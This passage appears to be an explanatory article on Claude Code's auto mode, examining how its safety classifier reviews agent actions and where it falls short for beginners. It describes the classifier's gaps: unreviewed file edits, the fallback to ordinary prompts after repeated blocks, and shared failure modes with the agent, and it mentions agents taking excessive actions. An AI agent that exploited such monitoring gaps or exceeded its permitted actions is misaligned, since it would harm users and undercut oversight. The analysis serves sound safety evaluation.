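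Anthropic acknowledges that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Few beginners can do that unaided, but one who pastes each command into a separate model and stops at every warning might come closer. Nobody appears to have compared this practice with auto mode. Auto mode makes it harder to keep up because most commands run before the user can ask about them. It also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions, which could have revealed what a beginner meant by a vague request.

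Some actions don't reach the classifier. In auto mode, Claude Code generally lets the agent edit files in the working directory without review. Anthropic reasons that users can inspect those edits with version control. That works for a programmer whose project is in Git, but a beginner who points the agent at a folder of letters and spreadsheets may have no earlier versions to restore.

When the classifier blocks an action, the user may not learn much about why. Claude Code shows a notification and lists the action in a menu, where the user can approve it for another try. The agent usually receives the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", without a written explanation. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to its ordinary prompts. A beginner then has to judge commands from a session in which the classifier has already blocked several actions. Beginners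 may pay more attention to these prompts because the prompts are rare, but Yan's participants still approved nearly half of the excessive actions that a model had referred to them.

The classifier is also less independent of the agent than another company's model would be. By default, it generally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, so the agent and the classifier may be closely related models, or the same one, and may make the same mistakes.

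Auto mode's classifier checks only the agent's actions, so it doesn't check a command that a beginner pastes from a chatbot or web page into their own terminal. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations, but a beginner may not know which operations are sensitive.
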